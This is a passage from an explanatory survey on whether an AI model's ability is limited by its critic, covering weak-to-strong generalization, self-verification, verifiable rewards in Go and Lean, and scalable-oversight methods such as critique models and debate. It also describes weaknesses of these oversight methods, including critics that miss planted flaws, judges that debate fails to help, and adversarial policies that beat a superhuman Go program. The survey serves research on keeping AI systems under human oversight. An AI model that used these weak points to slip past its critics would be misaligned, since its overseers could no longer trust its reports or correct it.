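The two models may also have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a teacher with 70%, can reach 75%.

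*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the knowledge comes from pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment on 471 snapshots of two models with about 7 billion parameters, saved at successive points in pretraining. The teachers had about 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were judging which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their teachers. Later ones did, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of each frozen model, so training on the teacher's labels could only select among internal features the model already had.

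Yao and colleagues also derived a limit for a simplified model of this process. After long training, the student's expected squared distance from the truth is at most about

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the step size, $G$ measures the randomness of individual updates, $\mu$ is how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth, and $\phi$ bounds the pull of the teacher's systematic errors. Smaller steps shrink the first term towards zero but do nothing to the second. This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the student must stop there, but in simulations the student did level off. With still more training it drifted back towards the teacher's accuracy as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

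These students all learned from labels, but Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on pretraining in reinforcement learning in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained models on as few as eight mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining improved for about 300 steps and gained 30 percentage points on a standard test. A Llama model twice its size neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 11 points. Eight problems can teach very little new mathematics, so most of the Qwen model's gain must have come from abilities it already had.

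The Llama model had learned to produce right answers through reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues gave an untrained version of it more mathematical pretraining and worked examples of reasoning. That version could then learn from scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards based on its own outputs. The worked examples were essential, and the pretraining strengthened their effect.

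Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be too easy. Pretraining data contains a great deal of human-level work, so the large model had already seen examples of the performance the teacher was trying to elicit. No such examples exist for work beyond human ability. Future models will probably also be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors.

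### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgement adds to its own work. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the outputs of a generator $f$. A verifier $g$ scores those outputs, and a weighting $w$ keeps the high-scoring ones or makes them more likely. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f),$$

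where $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the reweighted set of outputs. The gap depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier has a true-positive rate of $t$ and a false-positive rate of $s$, filtering improves accuracy by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-s)}{p\,t + (1-p)\,s}.$$

For the imperfect verifier described earlier, with $p = 0.25$, $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, the gap is 50 points. The gap is positive only if $t$ exceeds $s$, and it shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1 because little is left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Here it is 50 out of 75 points, or 67%.

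They drew 128 answers per question from models in several families and had models score them. On mathematics problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, although these models got some answers right. With suitable checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model checked another, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, because the stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. A weaker model checking a stronger one did not always help, which counts against the hope that human judgement will stay useful indefinitely.

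Sudoku directly tests the NP analogy, since large sudokus are hard to solve but easy to check. Even on small four-by-four grids, only the largest models benefited.

| Qwen-2 model | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from self-checking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 |

The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy. The others could not carry out the check, even though checking a sudoku is simple in theory. An easy check helps only if the critic can perform it. These models are old, and the threshold for performing the check has certainly moved, but this limitation still applies.

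On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either knows a fact or does not, so checking adds nothing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show in *The Future of Facts* that this explanation is too simple. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Recognition also lasted longer when training moved on to other material.

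Frontier models showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. At those rates, if two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the false one about 2% of the time.

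The two studies' findings probably differ because their candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer for the model to recognise, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to produce it themselves, which a model that half knows a fact may never do.

Davidson and colleagues also found that a model retrained on a changed fact stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, alongside the new one. A critic updated in this way would keep rewarding outdated answers.

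### Why a model that judges itself stops improving

A model with a positive gap can train on the answers it accepts, then repeat the process. Song and colleagues found that this quickly stops working. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The same imperfect verifier shows why. Suppose that after each round the policy learns to reproduce exactly the mix of answers the verifier accepted.

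| Round | Accuracy if the verifier repeats its mistakes | Accuracy if its mistakes are random each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.6% |

If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round of checking removes every wrong answer it can detect. It accepts all the wrong answers that remain, so further rounds bring no improvement. Random mistakes would not stop progress, but when a model judges its own work, many of its mistakes are likely to be systematic, because the misunderstanding that produced an answer can also make it look right.

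Song and colleagues found that after several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but many draws were less likely to include at least one right answer. The model had probably discarded rare correct answers that it failed to recognise. Combining checking methods that made different mistakes helped a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass three methods gave 3.7.

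Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of such training with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer of its own, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer it selects after scoring several. Lower is better for both, and the difference between them drives learning:

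$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_s - U_v) - b.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the speeds at which the solver and the verifier improve, with $\alpha$ the larger, and $k$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks at a rate that falls as the gap closes, so both quantities approach a limit exponentially:

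$$U_s(t) \approx U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},$$

where $G_0$ is the initial gap. Take $b = 0$, with the solver starting at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7. If the verifier never improves, the solver ends at 0.7, exactly the verifier's level. If the verifier improves a third as fast as the solver, they meet at 0.55. The model can pass its original standard of judgement only to the extent that training improves the judgement too.

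The curves fitted ten rounds of training well, explaining over 90% of the variation in the main experiments. But Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the observed pattern rather than deriving them from how networks learn. Uncertainty is also a doubtful measure of quality, since a model can grow more confident in a wrong answer. In these experiments, though, accuracy also rose. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 30% to 45% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

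The model needs outside information or judgement to get past the limit. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On competition problems, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and a Llama model's by 3.4. On grade-school problems, where self-training had already brought both models to within three points of DeepSeek-V3, it raised one model's score by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.8. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference.

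A verifier can take a policy further than a teacher's answers can, because it does not need a better answer in advance. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares the two on three reasoning tasks. One method trained a strong student to copy the change that training had made to a weak teacher. The student slightly surpassed the teacher, then levelled off. Another method took its updates from a verifier and used the teacher's change only to adjust the strength of those updates in one direction. That student kept improving and finished highest on all three tasks.

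### When it pays to learn the critic first

Training an easily learned critic first can also make better use of human preference pairs than training the policy on them directly. In principle, the extra step should have no advantage, because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it came from, and sampling from the policy adds none.

In practice, training with a reward model works better than training directly on preference data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues used the same preference data to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts both ways. GPT-4o preferred the directly trained model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The researchers then sampled new summaries from that model, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. This raised the win rate to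 59.3% without new human judgements, while a second pass of direct training raised it to only 52.2%.

Their explanation is that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and neural networks learn simple rules from less data. Optimising against a simple critic then limits the search to policies that such a critic would favour. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its outputs about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. However, they drew at most 25 outputs per prompt, which puts far less optimisation pressure on a critic than a long training run does.

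The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. In a second test, they scored full summaries by how many words matched, in order, a human-written summary the model never saw. A critic has to know the hidden summary to judge by that standard, and a policy that knew the summary could copy it.

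| Task | Direct training | After further training with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Matching a hidden summary, overlap score | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage shrank to about one point on two-word summaries and disappeared on the hidden-summary task. Swamy and colleagues also tested five other explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, and found evidence that none was sufficient alone. The results come from small models and mostly from summarisation, but they suggest that when good work is easier to recognise than to produce, developers do better to use scarce human judgements to train a critic than to train the policy directly.

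## The view that exact checks remove the ceiling

Some tasks need neither human judgements nor a trained critic, because a fixed rule decides what counts as success. If the rule's score always equals true quality, the rule makes no ranking errors and sets no ceiling on the policy's performance. The policy can still fail, but only by not finding good outputs. Supporters of this view start with board games, where programs trained on exact scores surpassed every human player years ago.

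### Games that come with a judge

In Go, a short scoring rule decides who has won. A program can apply the rule to a game between players stronger than any human as easily as to any other game.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) dropped that stage in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

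AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position $s$, the network gives each move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$ and estimates the final result as a number $v$ between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Before each move, the program spends 1,600 rounds exploring how the game might continue. In each round it works forward from the current position, always following the move with the highest value of

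$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average estimate from the continuations already explored through that move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried. A move that looks good at first but leads to bad positions soon gets a smaller share of the rounds. The final shares, $\pi$, are a better guide to play than the network's first guess.

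When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log P(s,a).$$

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the sum pulls the network's first guess towards the choices that the search reached after 1,600 rounds. The improved network then guides the next search to better choices, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. If the search overrates a kind of position, the program tends to lose from it, and those losses lower the estimate.

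The program played much better with search than without it throughout training. After 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network without search had 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000.

Song and colleagues found that self-judging models stopped improving within two or three rounds. AlphaGo Zero also generates all its own training data, but the rules of Go determine who won, so the network's misjudgements don't become the standard for the next round.

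After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught program, but the self-taught program played better within a day. AlphaZero (2018) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi. It passed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six.

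Two-player games have two further advantages for training. First, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which guarantees there is a strategy no opponent can beat on average, so training has a fixed target. Second, a policy playing a copy of itself wins about half its games at any skill level, so it always has both successes and failures to learn from.

### Answer keys, tests and proof checkers

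Unlike a game, a mathematics problem doesn't end in a win or a loss, so developers have to get an exact score from another source. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates tasks that come with their own test, such as programming jobs with test cases, from training problems that a developer can check only with extra information, such as contest questions with an answer key. Without the key, checking a contest answer is almost as hard as working it out.

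Someone has to know the answers before they can write an answer key, so no key can reward a policy for an answer nobody knows yet. The exceptions are problems built backwards from their answers, as when a developer multiplies two large primes and asks the policy for the factors. A policy can still learn from a key to solve the kinds of problems it covers faster and more reliably than the people who wrote it, and may go on to solve new ones.

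Proof checkers do not have this restriction. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program to check every step. The program checks a proof of a famous open problem the same way it checks a student exercise. Unless it has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, and nobody needs to know beforehand whether the statement is true.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), used Lean as its critic. A language model first turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, using a search modelled on AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs it found. Mistranslations did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean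 checks a proof of it just as reliably.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. One of the three was the hardest in the contest, which only five of 609 contestants solved. A companion program solved the geometry problem, and together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed days of computing for problems that contestants have hours to solve.

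Like Lean, software tests can judge solutions nobody has written before. They are less exact because they try only some inputs, and a program can pass every test and still not be what its users want.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, generalises from cases like these. His law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches true quality, and the check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. When a task meets these conditions, a developer can update the model many times, and each update carries a lot of information.

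Wei gives examples of tasks that are far easier to check than to do, tasks where the two are about equally hard, and tasks that are harder to check. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it.

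Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a contest answer is trivial. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of test cases can check it in seconds. The key or the tests need to be prepared only once and can then be reused for every later attempt, whether the policy makes 64 attempts or a million. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones speeds up checking, but the checker still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

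Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes programs, scores them and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve practises on the same problem it has to solve. That would be cheating in ordinary machine learning, but it is acceptable for an open problem because the goal is to find one good solution.

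As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence. Benchmark results show that AI tends to solve easily checked tasks, but researchers rarely build benchmarks for tasks that are hard to check, so the results are little help in estimating how much slower progress is on those tasks.

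### Attempts that are cheap to repeat

Computer use, meaning work such as ordering goods or filing taxes through ordinary websites, fits the law poorly. Checking whether the right item arrived is easy, yet by mid-2026 models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at mathematics and code. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed an explanation: a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point.

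For a coding task, a developer can give each of a thousand agents a copy of the same software and have them all try to add the same missing feature. They can't practise this way on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but in June 2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Dwarkesh expects this to become less of an obstacle as AI gets better at building the imitations. He also mentions other possible explanations for slow progress on computer use, such as the shortage of good visual training data and the huge number of tokens that video takes up, so the slow progress does not prove that the difficulty of repeating tasks is the cause.

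The idea is a little older. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. Karpathy says this requires an environment that the developer can reset, that allows many attempts, and that supplies a reward.

Repetition matters because today's training methods need many examples. A single success involves many decisions, and a developer learns which ones mattered by comparing it with other attempts from the same starting point. A court case or an election has a clear result, but nobody can replay the trial or the campaign a thousand times with small changes. When someone starts a business, the market will also have changed by the next attempt.

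The conditions are easier to weigh when applied to particular tasks.

| Condition | Proof in Lean | Web application | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | yes, once people settle the formal statement | for functions, mostly; for design, no | partly; people value weight, energy and lifespan differently |
| Fast check | usually seconds or minutes | usually seconds or minutes, with automatic tests | years |
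| Many checks at once | yes | yes | only with thousands of volunteers |
| Verdict follows quality | almost perfectly | as well as the tests do | loosely, since health has many other causes |
| Degrees of quality | no, only accepted or rejected | yes, such as the share of tests passed | yes, such as the size of the effect |
| Cheap to repeat and reset | yes | yes in a private copy, no on a live site | no |

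A Lean proof either passes or fails, so it doesn't meet the condition about degrees of quality, but mathematics has still advanced faster than almost any other field. That condition therefore seems to matter less than the others, perhaps because an average over many pass-or-fail verdicts also shows gradual progress. The diet meets that condition but almost none of the others.

The length of diet trials alone would rule out training on diets in the usual way. Suppose a run needs 1,000 updates, and each must wait for the results of the one before. Checking would take about half an hour in total if each check took two seconds, but 5,000 years if each check were a five-year trial, however many volunteers took part at once.

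### What AI proved in 2026

The view predicts that AI will pass human experts first where exact checks exist. AI did so in mathematics in 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds that waves can focus very sharply only for brief periods, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Its main new idea is an auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

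The same announcement included a disproof, also checked in Lean, of the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking a proposed solution is still far quicker than any known way of finding one, but the gap is smaller than most computer scientists had believed.

Another result, on whether the equations behind the strong nuclear force have a rigorous mathematical foundation, had no Lean version, and OpenAI asked physicists to review it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes all the manuscripts as a form of raw research data that people still have to turn into understanding. A proof checker shows that an argument is valid, but not whether anyone has learned much from it.

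These results came during a few months in which AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved on 20 November.

In an earlier release, on 6 October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. People had to check the others, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are often easy to confirm.

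Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be quick. The release's most famous result is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a reader can check it without following the 199-page paper.

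Proof checkers can also judge software, and a proof covers every input, while tests cover only some. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. People spent about 20 person-years verifying the seL4 operating system kernel. A developer who wants a policy to write secure code could reward it for proofs that the code is free of certain flaws, instead of relying on a reviewer to find each one. The proofs guarantee only the properties that someone has written down.

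### What the developers have disclosed about training

All this shows that models now do superhuman work where exact checks exist. It is weaker evidence that using exact checks in training produced this ability, because the developers have published little about how they trained these models.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI (2026) had neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor aimed it at that problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of its Astra model, at a total cost of about $2,000 in tokens. The model found each argument, then worked with people to write the manuscripts, and only afterwards produced a Lean version. In those ten cases Lean confirmed a finished argument, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it guided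 the search. OpenAI did not say in either announcement which rewards the models received in training. For the October release, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Exact checks almost certainly played some part. In a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training that year, typically using mathematics and code puzzles. Kim suspects that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by having a model compare written proofs with expert ones. If so, the critic was a model with good reference material rather than an exact check.

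AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof are better evidence for the mechanism because their developers published the whole training loop, and the only outside judgement in it came from the rules of Go or from the Lean proof checker. Their results are less spectacular, however.

### When the policy never finds a right answer

OpenAI's model produced no publishable result on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems it received. Lean could have checked a formal proof of almost any of them, so the main difficulty was finding a proof. Even perfect verification doesn't help a policy that produces no correct answers.

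The same limit applies in training. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts includes at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

With a success rate $p$ of one in 10,000 and groups of 64 attempts, only about one group in 157 contains a success. In every other group, all the attempts score zero and the policy learns nothing. Self-play avoids this problem because one of the two players always wins. AlphaProof addressed it by generating many variations on a hard problem, some of them easier, and training on those first.

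Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the limit is severe in practice. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* they compared models before and after training with verifiers, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had hundreds.

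For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%.

| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable, but has also removed a rare approach that the harder problem needed. Yue and colleagues found something similar on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved every problem the trained one did, plus four more. They concluded that training with verifiers had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had not enabled them to solve new problems. Training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning did enable it to solve new ones.

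Lucky guesses complicate the comparison, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound derivation for most of these problems. They also saw the pattern in programming, where a guess will rarely pass the tests. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which counted an attempt as a success only if a judging model also approved its reasoning. On AIME problems the trained model then stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, though that result depends on how well the judging model can assess reasoning.

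Longer and more varied training may also change the outcome. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, so the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed to solve however many attempts it had. Gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On mathematics, where it was already strong, gains were small, and sometimes negative when the models had many attempts.

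ProRL disproves the strong claim that training with verifiers can never extend what a model can do, but Yue and colleagues' results still describe many shorter runs. Part of the dispute is about how many attempts a model needs. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle the original model could eventually produce any proof. But if that would take a trillion attempts, raising the chance to one in ten is in practice a new ability. OpenAI's announcements of May and August do not compare the models with versions that had only gone through pretraining, so we cannot tell how much of the ability behind the 2026 proofs came from reinforcement learning.

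### Perfect scores and unfamiliar opponents

An exact critic scores only the outputs it receives, so a policy can be superhuman in situations that come up in training and weak in others. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mostly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of their games.

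The opponent was a poor player that human amateurs could beat easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help.

The rules of Go gave KataGo the right result in every training game, so its weakness did not come from scoring errors. But Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and a program that trains mainly against itself rarely sees strategies it would never choose. Theory guarantees that an unbeatable strategy exists, but not that a training run of realistic length will find it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers. Some of the defences stopped the known attack,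 but newly trained attackers beat all three.

With more than two players, even the guarantee no longer holds. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time and need allies to win. The rules score the result exactly, but a good move depends on how the other players expect people to behave. Driving depends on shared expectations too. A driver who has practised only where everyone keeps left will drive badly in France, where people keep right.

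In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train a program from scratch on the version of Diplomacy without messages between players. The program became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, it learned a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and it did poorly when playing among them.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues remedied this by adding a KL penalty for moving away from a model of how people play. Their two programs ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. RLHF developers use such a penalty because they don't fully trust the critic, but the critic in Diplomacy was exact, and the penalty instead kept the programs' play compatible with the people they would meet.

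## The view that critics can improve along with the model

The fourth view is that developers can improve the critic's judgement with the same models and training methods that improve the policy. The ceiling argument assumes that this judgement stays much the same while the policy improves. Developers depend on such judgement for most tasks, because few can be checked as exactly as a game of Go or a formal proof.

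In Sun and colleagues' equations for self-improvement, progress stops because the verifier improves more slowly than the solver. If both improved at the same speed, the gap between them would persist and progress would continue at a steady pace. Training a model on its own verdicts does not make the critic improve that fast, so the critic needs reliable information from another source. The proposed methods differ mainly in which source they use.

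### Models that help people find flaws

A model can help a human judge by writing a critique that points out specific flaws, which the judge then only has to confirm.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. Labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. In summaries that people had written to mislead, assisted labellers found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were also better at criticising their own work. However, the models could apparently detect some flaws that they did not put into words, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed as models got larger.

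Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and the rankings were used to train a reward model for CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

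Planted bugs provide the reliable signal here, since the contractor who inserted each one knows it is there. Models trained without them did much worse. CriticGPT's main weakness was reporting bugs that didn't exist, and critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

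McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels. They caution that critiques may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, and training reinforces consistent errors.

People can also critique the critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46% of a set of Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions, more than the human participants did. People who critiqued its answers reached 53%, and people who critiqued those critiques reached 56%. So people could improve on a model that was better than they were at the task, though the model was small and critiquing the critiques added only three percentage points.

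*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every code change OpenAI's developers propose internally, and that over 80% of the developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions suggest that the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

Models perform poorly as critics of research plans when tested with planted flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of proposed machine-learning experiments that differed only by one inserted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They favoured proposals that were specific, transparent about procedure and conventional, even when those features contained the flaw. Judging a real proposal should be harder still, because there is no sound version of it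 to compare it with.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge who reads a single critique sees only one side of the argument. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposing positions, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge, who can be a person or a weaker model.

Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater presents a 1,000-step calculation with a false result. The opponent points out that the value after step 500 is already wrong, so there must be a mistake in the first half, and then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, only one step is in dispute, and a judge can check it without being able to follow the whole calculation.

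Some direct evidence supports this view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges best when defending positions the models believed. But arguing against their beliefs could lead the models to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

Debate has helped human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing a single advocate made no significant difference. Guessing would have scored 50%, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The gain therefore came mostly from correcting misconceptions, and many judges were still wrong after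 the debate.

In most settings, debate did not help model judges nearly as much as it helped human judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance.

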